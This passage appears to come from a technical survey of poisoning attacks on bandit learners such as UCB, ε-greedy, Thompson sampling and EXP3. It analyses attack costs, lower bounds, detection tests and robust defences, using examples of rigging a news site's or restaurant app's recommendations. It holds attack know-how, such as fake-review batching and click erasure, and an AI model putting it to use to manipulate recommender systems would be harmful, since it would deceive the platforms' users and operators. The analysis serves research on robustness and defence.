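All three lower-bound theorems assume two arms with Gaussian rewards and the same σ, with the target's mean lower by Δ. The attacker may know the means and the horizon, and may alter the rewards of both arms. Zuo states that the results extend to more arms but proves them only for two.

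For UCB, suppose the attack has worked well enough that the better arm has had at most T/26 pulls. Let t be the last round in which UCB pulls the target. This round comes late in the run, and by then the target has had at least about 25 times as many pulls as the better arm. UCB picks the arm with the highest score, so in round t

(target's average) + 3σ√(log t/N_K) ≥ (better arm's average) + 3σ√(log t/N),

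where N is now the number of pulls of the better arm before round t.

Without an attacker, the better arm would be ahead on both terms. Its average would be higher by about Δ, and its bonus would be at least five times the target's because it has had so few pulls. The attacker must have closed this distance. A total change of C can move the two averages towards each other by at most C/N, since the better arm has the smaller number of pulls. After multiplying by N, we get

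C ≥ NΔ + 2.4σ√(N log t) − N·(β(N) + β(N_K)).

The coefficient 2.4 is four fifths of 3, because the target's bonus offsets at most a fifth of the better arm's bonus. The last term allows for random variation in the genuine rewards. The first two terms are smallest at N = 1, where they add up to Δ plus a multiple of σ√(log T).

Zuo's proof has 2.8 where it should have 2.4, apparently because it subtracts a fifth of one unit instead of a fifth of three. The stated constant of 0.22 depends on this error, but the theorem still holds with 2.4. If the better arm has been pulled at most √T times, the allowance for random variation is smaller than Zuo assumes, and subtracting it from 2.4 leaves about 0.58. If the arm has been pulled more often, the gap term NΔ alone exceeds √T·Δ, which is far more than the theorem requires once T is large.

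The constant is very conservative. As T grows, the target's bonus and the noise in a single reward become negligible relative to √(log T). The same argument then gives a minimum of Δ + 3σ√(log T) to leading order. This matches the previous section's estimate for a single early deduction, so an attacker who knows the means and the horizon can achieve it. An attacker who knows neither needs more than this minimum, and Zuo suggests that the extra log log factor comes from not knowing the horizon.

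### Three minimum costs

These three theorems hold for horizons above an unspecified constant. The ε-greedy learner explores with probability εₜ = 2c/t, so each arm receives a random pull with probability c/t.

| Learner | If the attack cost is below | the better arm gets more than | with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | Δ + 0.22σ√(log T − 1) | T/26 pulls | 0.9 |
| Thompson sampling | Δ + 0.1√(log T) | T/10 pulls | 0.81 |
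| ε-greedy | cΔ log T/6 | T/4 pulls | 0.8 |

T/26 is under 4% of the rounds, so the UCB theorem alone would allow an attacker that subtracts too little to keep UCB on the target arm in the other 96%. Such an attacker usually loses far more than 4% of the rounds. In the two-arm problem with T = 100,000, an attacker with full knowledge needs to subtract about 2.01 from the better arm's first reward. Suppose it subtracts 1.91, about 5% less, and can't subtract any more later. If we ignore noise, UCB tries the better arm again around round 12,000 and receives an unaltered reward of 1. This raises the arm's average from −0.91 to just above zero, and UCB pulls it in nearly all of the remaining 88,000 rounds.

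Thompson sampling recovers more gradually. If the attacker has a budget of Δ + 0.1√(log T), the learner still pulls the better arm in any given round with probability above T^(−0.1). With probability 0.9, this produces at least T^(0.8) pulls between rounds T/5 and T/2. These pulls add enough genuine rewards that the earlier deduction hardly affects the arm's average. In the second half of the run, the learner pulls the better arm in a constant share of rounds.

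For ε-greedy, the proof looks at the last round in which the learner exploits and picks the target. In that round, the target must have a higher average reward than the better arm. With high probability, the learner has already pulled the better arm at least ½c log T times while exploring. To keep that arm's average below the target's, the attack must have cost at least N·(Δ − 2β(N)), where N is again the number of pulls of the better arm. Once β(N) is below Δ/3, this exceeds cΔ log T/6. The 2018 attack costs about cΔ log T in the long run, so it is within a factor of six of the minimum.

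The proof's estimate of the number of random pulls applies only when the expected number is at least 59 for each arm. An ε-greedy learner with εₜ = 1/t, as in the two-arm example, does not reach that number until about round 10⁵¹. The order log T is still right for such a learner, but the theorem gives no guarantee at realistic horizons.

The lower bounds for UCB and ε-greedy both contain N, the number of genuine rewards from the better arm that the attacker has to counteract. Against UCB, one large early change keeps N at one or two, as the previous section explained. Thompson sampling behaves similarly, though it explores through unlikely draws instead of a bonus. ε-greedy's random pulls don't depend on the arms' average rewards, so N is at least about c log T whatever the attacker does.

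### When rewards have limits

The low-cost attacks on UCB need rewards that can fall as low as the attacker likes. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows what changes when both the true and the altered rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Two arms' average rewards can then differ by at most 1, so UCB has to return to any arm whose bonus exceeds the others' by more than 1. The paper uses the bonus √(8 log t/N), where N is the number of times the arm has been pulled, and this stays above 1 until the arm has had 8 log t pulls.

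Rangi and colleagues use this to derive a property they call conservativeness. At any sufficiently late round t (after about 13,000 rounds for two arms), UCB has pulled every arm at least log(t/2) times, even if an adversary chose every reward. They use it to prove that if the attack cost is at most (log T)^(1−η), for any fixed η between 0 and 1, UCB's regret still grows more slowly than T. Making the regret grow in proportion to T therefore requires an attack cost of order log T, whether or not the attacker has a target arm.

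So with bounded rewards, UCB is no longer at a disadvantage to ε-greedy, at least in how the attack cost grows with T. This does not contradict Zuo, because the attacker there would use rewards that a system with bounded rewards rejects.

Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, show another lower bound, for an attacker who doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses. An attack designed to work on all learners with regret of order T^α must have an expected cost of at least order T^α on some learner and some problem. Zuo's attacker can have a much lower cost because it knows the learner's exact rule and uses that rule to set its margin.

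Zuo's results are still the standard for attackers who know the rule and can make unlimited changes. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues still described the attacks on UCB and Thompson sampling as near-optimal. Their newer lower bounds are on the number of fake records rather than on changes to rewards, so they do not tighten Zuo's.

### Whether ε-greedy is safer in practice

On the news site from the first section, an attacker must erase more clicks to control UCB than to control the other of the two algorithms. The attacker wants the site to show article B instead of the more popular A, and can erase clicks but cannot record a reward below zero. This example ignores noise and assumes the attacker knows the click rates, which are 5% for A and 4% for B.

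Under ε-greedy with the standard amount of exploration, the site shows A about 49,000 times in the first million rounds. The attacker has to lower A's click rate by just over one percentage point, which means erasing about 490 clicks. Under UCB, the attacker's best option is to erase every click on A. Even then, A's bonus makes the site show it about 15,000 times. Readers click on 5% of those showings, so the attacker has to erase about 750 clicks.

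With unbounded rewards, the ranking depends on how much ε-greedy explores. For example, with two arms, σ = 1 and a gap of 0.1, ε-greedy with exploration probability 1/t pulls the better arm at random about six times in 100,000 rounds. An attacker who knows the means has to remove a total of about 0.6 from that arm's rewards, compared with about 10 against UCB. The total grows as log T for ε-greedy and √(log T) for UCB, so attacking ε-greedy eventually requires a larger total change, but only after more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰ rounds.

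An ε-greedy learner with so little exploration has no guarantee of low regret on this problem. The standard guarantee requires c above 1/Δ², or 100 here, and at that rate the minimum attack cost would exceed 100. But more exploration also increases the learner's regret when nobody attacks. With two arms, the regret from exploration and the minimum attack cost are both about cΔ log T, so raising the minimum attack cost by one unit adds about one unit to the learner's ordinary regret.

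If the algorithm explored at a constant rate, the attack cost would have to grow in proportion to T. Zuo proposes a defence of this kind, but Zeng and colleagues point out that its regret also grows in proportion to T when there is no attack.

A learner might also detect the attack. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose a test that compares each arm's averages over time. After every pull, the learner computes an interval extending β(N) on either side of the arm's current average. If the intervals for one arm have no point in common, the learner reports an attack. When the rewards are genuine, the probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ.

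Wang and colleagues prove similar results for UCB and for ε-greedy with enough exploration. If the first reward the learner records is more than β(1) above the target's mean, then with high probability an attack that evades the test cannot succeed at low cost. These results give ε-greedy no clear advantage, although its random pulls supply more averages to compare. Zuo's attack on UCB alters the better arm's first reward. In the two-arm example, UCB usually doesn't pull that arm again within 100,000 rounds, so the test has only one average for the arm and nothing to compare it with.

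## Why every learner with low regret can be steered

Jun and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the arms' means can steer any learner with logarithmic regret. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts the gap between that arm's mean and the target's, plus a small margin, from the reward. Some attacks work without the means but require knowing the learner's rule, because the attacker chooses the margin to suit UCB, Thompson sampling or ε-greedy. In 2019, Liu and Shroff proposed an attack that requires knowing neither the means nor the rule.

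### Estimating the gap from unaltered rewards

They call the attack ACE, for "adaptive attack by constant estimation". The attacker keeps its own average of each arm's unaltered rewards. When the learner pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker subtracts

max{ 0, (honest average of arm i) − (target's average) + β(Nᵢ) + β(N_K) },

where β is the confidence width from the 2018 attacks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the attacker always subtracts more than the gap Δᵢ between arm i and the target, but less than Δᵢ + 2β(Nᵢ) + 2β(N_K), with Δᵢ counted as zero for an arm worse than the target. In the two-arm problem from the earlier sections (means 1 and 0, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05), if we ignore noise, it subtracts 1.62 from the better arm's first reward and about 1.06 from its hundredth.

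The theorem assumes that the learner's regret is of order log T with probability at least 1 − δ. It states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, ACE gets the target arm T − o(T) pulls at an attack cost of order

Σᵢ (Δᵢ + 4β(1)) · log T,

where the sum runs over the non-target arms. An attacker who knew the means would pay about the same without the term 4β(1). Liu and Shroff present this as the first proof that no good bandit algorithm is immune to an online attack.

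In a short proof, they argue that ACE subtracts more than the gap, so the target looks like the best arm. They conclude "by the same argument" as for an attack that subtracts a constant that the learner pulls every other arm only about log T times. That argument does not apply to ACE as it stands, for two reasons.

### The margin shrinks

A constant larger than the gap leaves a fixed distance between the target and the other arm, so the regret bound limits how often the learner pulls the other arm. ACE exceeds the gap only by the confidence widths, which shrink with every pull, so the distance between the two arms shrinks as the attack goes on.

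Against UCB this makes the theorem's logarithmic cost wrong. After N pulls of the better arm, the attacker has overshot by about 2β(N) per pull on average. (The factor 2 comes from the wider early overshoots, since the average of 1/√n for n up to N is about 2/√N.) UCB returns to the arm when the arm's bonus exceeds that overshoot:

3σ√(log t / N) > 2β(N) = σ√( (8/N) · log(π²KN²/3δ) ).

Both sides fall as 1/√N, so N cancels everywhere except inside the logarithm on the right. UCB therefore keeps returning to the arm until N is of order t^(9/16).

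In the two-arm problem without noise, UCB pulls the better arm roughly 130 times in the first 100,000 rounds and 570 times in the first million. If the count grew logarithmically, it would have risen by only a fifth. Over the same interval, the attack cost rises from about 140 to 600. Noise changes these counts but not the pattern, because it moves the arm's average by only about σ/√N.

The attack on UCB still succeeds by the usual definition, since T^(9/16) is a vanishing share of T. But its cost is high, as Liu and Shroff found in their simulations of the two-arm problem. ACE's cost was only slightly higher than that of the 2018 attack when the learner was ε-greedy, whose random picks don't depend on the margin, but much higher when the learner was UCB. They attributed the difference to ACE's working without knowledge of the algorithm. An attacker could avoid most of the extra cost by also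 subtracting a small fixed margin.

### The rewards drift

The other problem is that a regret bound for stochastic bandits assumes that each arm's rewards come from one fixed distribution. Under ACE, the rewards that the learner sees from the better arm start around −0.62 and drift up towards the target's mean of 0, so the bound does not apply. One can still work out what UCB does with such rewards, as above, but a theorem about every learner must also cover more unusual algorithms.

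Consider a learner that runs UCB together with the detection test from the previous section, which compares an arm's averages over time. After an alarm, it pulls arms at random for the rest of the run. False alarms are rare, so on genuine rewards the learner has logarithmic regret with high probability, as the theorem requires. Under ACE, ignoring noise, the test reports an attack at the better arm's seventeenth pull. From then on the target gets half the pulls, and the attack fails. (The learner does badly too, but it does not do what the attacker wants.)

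Later papers prove similar results by keeping the altered rewards' distributions fixed. Rangi and colleagues do it for rewards between 0 and 1 by setting every non-target reward to 0. The learner then faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target has mean μ_K and every other arm pays nothing, so its regret on the rewards it sees is exactly μ_K times the number of non-target pulls. If the learner's regret is of order log T/Δ for each inferior arm, the attack cost is at most of order

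(K − 1) · log T / μ_K².

This is the click-erasing attack on the news site from the previous section. It works without knowledge of the learner or estimates of the gaps, and requires only that the target's mean be above zero. With unbounded rewards, the attacker would need to know a value below the target's mean.

Rangi and colleagues concede that setting rewards to 0 may lower them "too much", so they offer a variant that subtracts twice an estimated gap. Doubling the gap keeps a fixed distance between the target and any arm that started out ahead of it. The altered rewards still drift, and to handle this the proof applies the regret bound as Liu and Shroff did.

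*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) covers learners that also use information about each visitor. Its proof compares the attacked problem with a fixed one in which every non-target arm has mean 0, and it requires only that the learner's regret be o(T), not logarithmic. So Liu and Shroff's broad conclusion still holds, although the attack that proves it is cruder than theirs.

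### Two worlds that look the same

A learner cannot, in general, recognise an attack and correct for it. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves this by adapting work by Bogunovic and colleagues (2021). The paper's setting is more general, but two arms are enough to show the idea.

| | Mean of arm 1 | Mean of arm 2 | Best arm |
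|---|---|---|---|
| World A, no attacker | 0.5 | 0 | arm 1 |
| World B, true rewards | 0.5 | 1 | arm 2 |
| World B, rewards the learner sees | 0.5 | 0 | apparently arm 1 |

Suppose the learner's regret in world A is 100 over a million rounds. Each pull of arm 2 adds 0.5 to that regret, so the learner pulls arm 2 about 200 times.

In world B, the attacker subtracts 1 from every reward of arm 2. If the noise is the same in both worlds, the learner sees the same reward distributions as in world A, so it behaves the same way and pulls arm 2 about 200 times. The attacker therefore subtracts about 200 in total. The learner loses 0.5 in each of the other 999,800 rounds, or about 500,000 in all.

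No detection test helps, because any test raises an alarm just as often in world A, where every reward is genuine, as in world B. ACE can be detected because it makes rewards drift, but this attacker causes no drift. Its attack is the oracle attack with a margin of 0.5, so it has to know the arms' mean rewards. A guarantee against every attacker has to cover attackers with that knowledge.

The figure of 200 is an average, so an attacker whose budget is capped at 200 could run out. He and colleagues therefore double the budget to 400. A count that averages 200 is below 400 at least half the time, so the attacker still causes an expected loss of about 250,000.

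An attacker needs a smaller budget when there are more arms. With eleven arms, one of mean 0.5 and ten of mean 0, a regret of 100 still allows only about 200 inferior pulls, so at least one of the ten inferior arms gets no more than 20. If that arm's true mean is instead 1, the attacker can make it look like 0 by changing its rewards by about 20 in total. In the theorem of He and colleagues, the number of arms appears as the dimension d. If a learner's regret without an attack is at most R on every problem, some attacker with a budget of order R/d can make its regret grow in proportion to T.

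All of this assumes the attack model. In the corruption model, hiding arm 2 from a learner that randomises would cost 1,000,000 instead of 200, because the attacker would have to lower the arm's reward in every round. Liu and Shroff give this difference as the reason Lykouris and colleagues could build a robust learner while they themselves found none.

### Lower regret makes the attack cheaper

In the two-world example, a learner with regret R in world A pulls arm 2 about 2R times, so the attack in world B costs about 2R. UCB has very low regret in world A. With σ = 0.1 and no noise in the actual rewards, it pulls arm 2 five times in a million rounds, so an attacker can hide the better arm from it in world B at a cost of about 5.

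A learner with low regret can be steered because its only protection is to check arm 2 often, and in world A every check adds to its regret. A learner with regret 50,000 would make 100,000 checks and force the attacker to change rewards by a total of about 100,000. Few operators would accept that much regret in ordinary use.

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) turns this into a limit on what any robust learner can promise. Suppose a learner does not know the attack budget C but guarantees regret of order

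T^α + C^β

for every C, with α below 1. Without an attack, the regret is of order T^α. By the two-world argument, an attacker with a budget of that same order can then force regret proportional to T. Putting C = T^α into the guarantee gives T^α + T^(αβ), and this has to be at least of order T or the guarantee would be false. Since α is below 1, the second term has to do it, so αβ ≥ 1, or

β ≥ 1/α.

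If the guarantee instead has the form T^α · C^β, the same substitution gives α + αβ ≥ 1, so β ≥ 1/α − 1.

The best possible worst-case regret without an attack is of order √T, so α = 1/2 and β is at least 2. Ignoring constants, a learner with this regret has no useful guarantee once the budget reaches about 1,000 over a million rounds. A learner with α = 3/4 can keep a useful guarantee up to a budget of about 32,000, but that guarantee allows regret of about 32,000 even without an attack. In the corruption model, learners can achieve regret that grows only in proportion to C, but here no learner can do so without knowing C.

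A learner that knows C in advance can avoid the trade-off by pulling arm 2 until the attacker must have run out of budget. Those extra pulls add to its regret whether or not there is an attacker. A later section describes algorithms that do this and others that meet the limit without knowing C.

Zuo also concludes that for any learner, some attack with a budget of o(T) keeps the learner's total reward a fixed fraction below the best possible, at arbitrarily long horizons. Either the learner already falls short by a fixed fraction without an attack, or its regret is low and the two-world attack applies, which leaves it with a shortfall of one half in world B.

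### Learners that assume nothing about the rewards

Some bandit algorithms don't assume that rewards come from fixed distributions. The best known is EXP3, which Peter Auer and three co-authors published in 1995. It gives each arm a weight and pulls arms at random in proportion to their weights. After each pull, it divides the loss (1 minus the reward, for rewards between 0 and 1) by the probability it had given that arm, and reduces the arm's weight exponentially in the result. The division compensates for pulling some arms less often than others.

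EXP3 has regret of order √T on any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, even by an adversary. Regret is the gap between the learner's total reward and that of the best single arm over the whole sequence. This guarantee applies to the rewards the learner sees, so it does not protect against an attacker who alters them. If the attacker makes the target the best arm in the altered sequence, the learner must pull the target to keep its regret low.

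Ma and Zhou's *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* describes an attack that exploits a learner's low regret. In the easy case, the target arm's reward is at least ρ in every round, for some constant ρ above zero. The attacker leaves that reward unchanged and sets every other arm's reward to 0. Each non-target pull then adds at least ρ to the learner's apparent regret. If the learner's regret over T rounds is at most M·T^α for some constant M, it can make at most M·T^α/ρ such pulls. Each of these pulls requires changing a reward by at most 1, so the attack cost, which is the total change to the rewards, is also at most M·T^α/ρ.

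The attacker's changes do not depend on the learner's past pulls, so the altered rewards are still fixed in advance and EXP3's guarantee applies to them. This is not true of ACE, which subtracts an amount that depends on how often the learner has pulled each arm.

On the news site, a single display of article B often earns nothing, but the article's average reward of 0.04 can replace ρ. The standard bound on EXP3's regret is √(2TK log K), which is about 1,665 for two articles and a million visitors. If the attacker erases every click on article A, EXP3 therefore shows A at most about 41,600 times, and the attacker erases at most about 2,100 clicks. The corresponding numbers of erased clicks were about 750 for UCB and 490 for ε-greedy.

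The general case includes targets that pay nothing at all. Pushing the other arms down to 0 then only produces a tie, so the attacker has to raise the target's reward as well. Earlier, this looked hopeless, because a target needs a constant lead to overtake an arm that the attacker has left alone. Here the other arms are already at 0, and a lead that shrinks over time will do. In round t, Ma and Zhou raise the target's reward to at least

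t^(−(1−α)/2).

For EXP3 the lead is t^(−1/4), or 0.1 in round 10,000 and 0.03 in round one million. A larger lead would raise the attack cost of each target pull, while a smaller one would allow more non-target pulls, each with an attack cost of up to 1. This choice balances the two effects and gives a total attack cost of order T^((1+α)/2), or T^(3/4) for EXP3. All the attacker needs to know about the algorithm is its regret rate α, or an upper bound on it.

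Here too, the attack cost is lower for a learner with lower regret. Raising the regret exponent α from 1/2 to 3/4 raises the cost from order T^(1/2) to T^(3/4) in the easy case, and from T^(3/4) to T^(7/8) in general.

The lower bound from the previous section, of order T^α for an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm, comes from a deliberately slow version of EXP3. Its learning rate η determines how strongly a loss reduces an arm's weight. Ma and Zhou prove that EXP3 pulls each arm at least

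T/K − ηT · (expected total loss it sees from that arm)

times on average. To drive it away from an arm that truly never loses, the attacker must therefore create a total loss of about 1/(ηK). With η of order T^(−α), that is of order T^α. The easy-case attack matches this. In the general case, a gap remains between T^α and T^((1+α)/2), and Ma and Zhou leave it open.

They also point out that a learner can have low regret and still be steered when arms are nearly tied. Suppose that over a million rounds one arm always pays 0.001 and the other always pays 0. A learner that pulls the second arm every time has a regret of only 1,000, which is within EXP3's guarantee. A seller whose product is almost as good as a rival's could capture all of a site's recommendations without the site's regret looking unusual.

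## Attacks during learning when the attacker's powers are limited

The lowest-cost attack on UCB alters only one or two rewards per arm. It works only if the attacker can set a reward to any number, sees every pull, and faces no checks on the data. Attackers of real systems would often lack at least one of these advantages. They can still succeed in many cases, but usually at a higher cost and only with certain target arms.

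### When a reward is only a click

Suppose the attacker could write any number into the news site's records and knew that the click rates are 5% for article A and 4% for article B, the target. When UCB first showed A, the attacker would record a reward of −5.6. If we ignore noise, UCB would then not show A again for the next million visitors.

A site that records clicks accepts only rewards of 0 and 1, so the attacker can lower A's reward only by erasing a click, and visitors click in just 5% of A's displays. Even if the attacker erases every click, A's average falls only to 0, which is 0.04 below B's. UCB's bonus for A is 1.5√(log t/N), which starts far larger than 0.04 and shrinks only as UCB shows A more often. This is why, in the earlier figures, UCB shows A about 15,000 times in a million rounds and the attacker erases about 750 clicks.

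The cost depends on how far the target's mean lies above the lowest possible reward, r_min. If the attacker sets every reward of a non-target arm to r_min, UCB pulls that arm at most about

9σ² log T/(μ_K − r_min)²

times. If B's click rate were 1% instead of 4%, UCB would show A about 122,000 times and the attacker would have to erase about 6,100 clicks. If nobody ever clicked on B, the attacker would have to invent clicks for B too, as against EXP3.

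The lower bound of order log T that Rangi and colleagues proved for UCB with rewards between 0 and 1 also applies to the number of altered rewards, because no single change can exceed 1. But their upper and lower bounds match only in how they grow with T. The lower bound relies on UCB pulling every arm at least 13 times in a million rounds, whatever the rewards. In the example, UCB shows A 15,000 times. Most of the difference comes from a factor of 1/μ_K², which is 625 for article B. The lower bound lacks this factor because it must also hold for targets whose mean reward is close to 1.

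*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* covers attacks on learners such as EXP3 when the target arm's reward is close to zero in some rounds. Each such round adds at most 1 to Ma and Zhou's bound on the attack cost. The bound is useful if the target's reward is seldom zero, but article B's reward is zero in 96% of rounds. This puts the bound close to T, the largest possible attack cost when no change exceeds 1.

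### Attacking without watching the learner

An attacker who can't see which arm the learner pulls can't wait for a particular pull and then lower its reward. It must work in the corruption model, choosing its changes to all arms' rewards before anyone knows the pull. In *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021) describe such an attack for rewards between 0 and 1. They measure its cost by the number of rounds in which the attacker changes any arm's reward, even if the learner pulls a different arm.

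The attack takes place at the start of the run.

1. For a while, the attacker sets every arm's reward to 0, including the target's.
2. For a second period, it sets the target's reward to 1 and every other arm's to 0.
3. It stops, and all later rewards are genuine.

The attacker sets the target's rewards to 0, along with those of every other arm, so that UCB divides its pulls evenly and each arm builds up a long record of zeros. If the target looked better from the start, UCB would soon favor it, leaving the other arms with only a few false rewards each. A few genuine rewards later on would then correct their averages.

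The length of the first phase follows from UCB's rule. Xu and colleagues use the bonus √(log T/N). After N zeros, a non-target arm's score is just this bonus. The target's score will later be at least about μ_K, so the other arm stays behind if

√(log T/N) ≤ μ_K, or N ≥ log T/μ_K².

Every arm needs that many zeros, so the attacker has to alter on the order of K log T/μ_K² rounds, where μ_K is again the target's distance above the lowest possible reward.

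On the news site with a million visitors, the attacker needs about 8,600 zeros for each article, so the first phase lasts about 17,300 rounds. The attacker then needs about 360 rounds of invented clicks to bring B's average back to 4%. The whole attack takes less than 2% of the run. In about nine tenths of the first phase, the attacker has nothing to change, because the visitor would not have clicked on either article. But if B's click rate were 0.5%, the first phase would last longer than the million rounds available.

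For Thompson sampling, Xu and colleagues prove a bound of the same order, with twice the leading term. For ε-greedy, they assume a constant exploration probability ε. After the attack ends, each non-target arm still gets about εT/K random pulls with genuine rewards of up to 1. To keep its average below μ_K, the attacker needs about εT/(Kμ_K) zero rewards for each arm, or εT/μ_K rounds in all. If the operator sets ε to T^(−1/3), a typical choice, this total is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

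The attacker uses the target's mean to decide when to stop. If it doesn't know the mean, it can keep all rewards at 0 while it estimates the mean from the genuine rewards, which it must then be able to observe. The cost is of the same order but can be much higher in practice. In the news example, Xu and colleagues' rule for ending the estimation requires about 78,000 observations of B. If the attacker gets one each time the site shows B, the first phase lasts about 155,000 rounds instead of 17,300.

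Xu and colleagues also prove a more general result about "mean-based" learners, which use only each arm's average reward and number of pulls. For these learners, a higher average never makes an arm less likely to be pulled, and more pulls never make an apparently inferior arm more likely to be pulled. Any such learner with low regret has some problem on which an attacker can cause regret proportional to T by altering o(T) rounds. The result does not establish that the attacker can choose the target on every problem. The proof compares three problems and shows that a learner that does well on two of them must fail on the third.

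EXP3 is not mean-based, and it resists this attack. Its regret guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards fixed in advance, and altering C rounds changes the comparison with the best arm by at most 2C. This is consistent with the earlier attack on EXP3, whose low cost depends on an attack model that counts only changes to rewards the learner receives.

The three-phase attack also works on systems that show a list of items instead of one. In *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (2025), Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir use it against two UCB-based ranking algorithms and prove that it succeeds with on the order of log T altered rounds. One of the algorithms assumes that a visitor reads down the list and clicks only the first attractive item, so the attackers promote the target items one after another in the second phase. Chattopadhyay and colleagues imagine a group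 of ordinary users who coordinate their clicks when a service launches. But the proof assumes that the group controls the feedback in every round of the first two phases, so no other visitor may click during that time.

### Adding fake records

A person with fake accounts can add feedback but can't erase anyone else's. In the model Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2025, the attacker can insert a fake record of pulling any arm at any time during learning, provided the system accepts the reward. The learner treats the record as a genuine pull, so it changes the arm's average reward, its number of pulls and the round number. Zeng and colleagues count the fake records and add up how far each fake reward lies from its arm's true mean. An attack succeeds only if both totals are o(T).

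Against UCB, the attacker first waits until a non-target arm has had N = 9σ² log T/Δ₀² pulls. It then adds enough records with the lowest possible reward to bring the arm's average down to

L = (target's average) − 2β(N_K) − Δ₀,

which is the ceiling from the 2018 attack on UCB. With n fake records, the arm's new average is (N·average + n·r_min)/(N + n), so the attacker needs

n = N · (average − L)/(L − r_min).

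By then the arm's bonus is too small to make up for the margin Δ₀ before the horizon, so UCB doesn't pull the arm again.

For example, suppose an app recommends one of two restaurants and records a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. Guests like restaurant A 90% of the time and the target, restaurant B, 80% of the time. With a million rounds, σ = 1/2, δ = 0.05 and Δ₀ = 0.15, the attacker waits until the app has recommended A 1,382 times. If we ignore noise, the app has recommended B about 380 times by then. The attacker then posts about 2,140 thumbs-down for A, which lower its average from 0.9 to 0.35. An attacker who knew the true means would need only about 460. The attacker posts the rest in case B's average after 380 visits is higher than its true mean.

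The attack is possible only if L is above r_min, since otherwise no valid record can bring the arm's average down to L. To guarantee this from the start, the main theorem assumes that

r_min < μ_K − 3β(1) − Δ₀.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and σ = 1/2, this never holds, because 3β(1) alone is more than 3. Zeng and colleagues point out that when the attacker adds the records, as in the restaurant example, L only has to exceed r_min by a fixed amount. On the news site, L would still be below zero after 50,000 displays of B, because 2β(N_K) is then about 0.033 and the attacker also needs a margin. An attacker who knew the click rates could succeed with about 15,000 fake non-clicks on A, which is about the number of times UCB would otherwise have to show A with its clicks erased.

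Posting thousands of bad reviews at once could also trigger a fraud filter. Zeng and colleagues therefore study an attacker who adds at most f records at a time, then waits and adds the next batch before UCB returns to the attacked arm. In the restaurant example, if we ignore noise, ten thumbs-down for A are enough to make UCB recommend only B for about the next 27 rounds, and another batch can then extend that period. The total number of fake records is of the same order as when the attacker adds them all at once.

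The proof is less useful for small batches. Its formula for the waiting time squares the distance between A's average and a safe lower limit for B's average, so it makes sense only after a batch has pushed A's average below that limit. In the restaurant example, the first batch would need about 1,100 thumbs-down. The theorem also uses a waiting time that the attacker calculates, so it doesn't cover a platform that imposes a longer wait than UCB allows.

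For other learners, Zeng and colleagues need a limit B on how many more times the learner will pull an arm whose average stays below another's. For ε-greedy, the random picks provide this limit. The attacker adds enough bad records to outweigh the genuine rewards from those B pulls and the N already on record, so the attack cost grows in proportion to N + B.

Genuine feedback can also arrive without a recommendation from the algorithm, for example when a guest finds restaurant A through a friend and reviews it. These reviews dilute the fake records. Zeng and colleagues show that the attack can still succeed if the number of such reviews is o(T), but if they arrive at a steady rate, the attacker may have to add fake ones at a steady rate too. This seriously limits the attack on review sites, where many reviewers chose the product for reasons other than the site's recommendation.

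### Swapping the chosen arm

In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2020) consider an attacker who can't change the rewards but can intercept the learner's choice and substitute another arm. The learner receives a genuine reward from the substitute but credits it to the arm it chose. The attack's cost is the number of swaps.

An attacker that knows which arm is worst substitutes it whenever the learner picks a non-target arm. Every non-target arm then appears to have the worst arm's mean, so the target looks best unless it is the worst arm. Suppose the news site has a third article, C, with a click rate of 1%. Each time UCB picks A, the attacker has the site show C instead. A then appears to have a 1% click rate, and if we ignore noise, UCB picks it about 24,000 times in a million rounds.

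An attacker who doesn't know the worst arm can look for it while attacking. The attacker keeps an average reward for each arm actually pulled, subtracts the confidence width β(N), and substitutes the arm with the lowest result. This reverses UCB's method, and the attacker soon settles on the worst arm. The attacker can do this because it knows which arm produced each reward, while the learner's averages mix rewards from several arms. With high probability, for a fixed number of arms and fixed gaps, UCB picks the target in all but about log T rounds, and the attacker makes on the order of log T swaps. The bound is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the target and the worst arm.

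Liu and Lai also prove a limit for the case where the target is the worst arm, like article B on the original two-article site. Swapping can't make the other arms look worse than the target, because no substitute has a lower average reward. They show that with on the order of log T swaps, no attacker can reduce UCB's non-target picks below order T^α, for any α less than 9/(64K). With two arms, α is less than 0.071, so the theorem doesn't rule out UCB picking the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

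With more swaps, an attacker can force even the worst arm, at least on a site that records clicks. The attacker replaces every non-target pull with the target, which makes all arms look equally good. It also replaces a random share p of the target's pulls with the best arm, which raises the target's apparent mean by pΔ, where Δ is the gap between the two arms' means. UCB then picks each other arm on the order of log T/(pΔ)² times. If p is T^(−1/3), the attacker makes on the order of T^(2/3) swaps in total, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is much more than log T but a vanishing share of the rounds as T grows.

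As a defence, Liu and Lai propose a version of UCB that needs an upper limit M on the number of swaps. If D is the gap between the best and worst arms, M swaps can shift the expected average of an arm with N pulls by at most MD/N. The algorithm adds an allowance for this shift to the arm's usual bonus. Because D is unknown, the algorithm first pulls every arm 2M times. The swaps can then shrink the expected gap between the best and worst arms' averages by at most D/2, so twice the largest difference between two arms' averages, with an allowance for noise, is a safe upper limit on D.

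For a fixed number of arms, the algorithm's regret is of order log T or M, whichever is larger. An attacker with only about log T swaps therefore can't control the algorithm if M is high enough. But the guarantee fails if the attacker makes more than M swaps, and the algorithm pulls every arm 2M times even if nobody attacks. If the operator of the three-article site sets M at 10,000, these pulls take up 60,000 displays.

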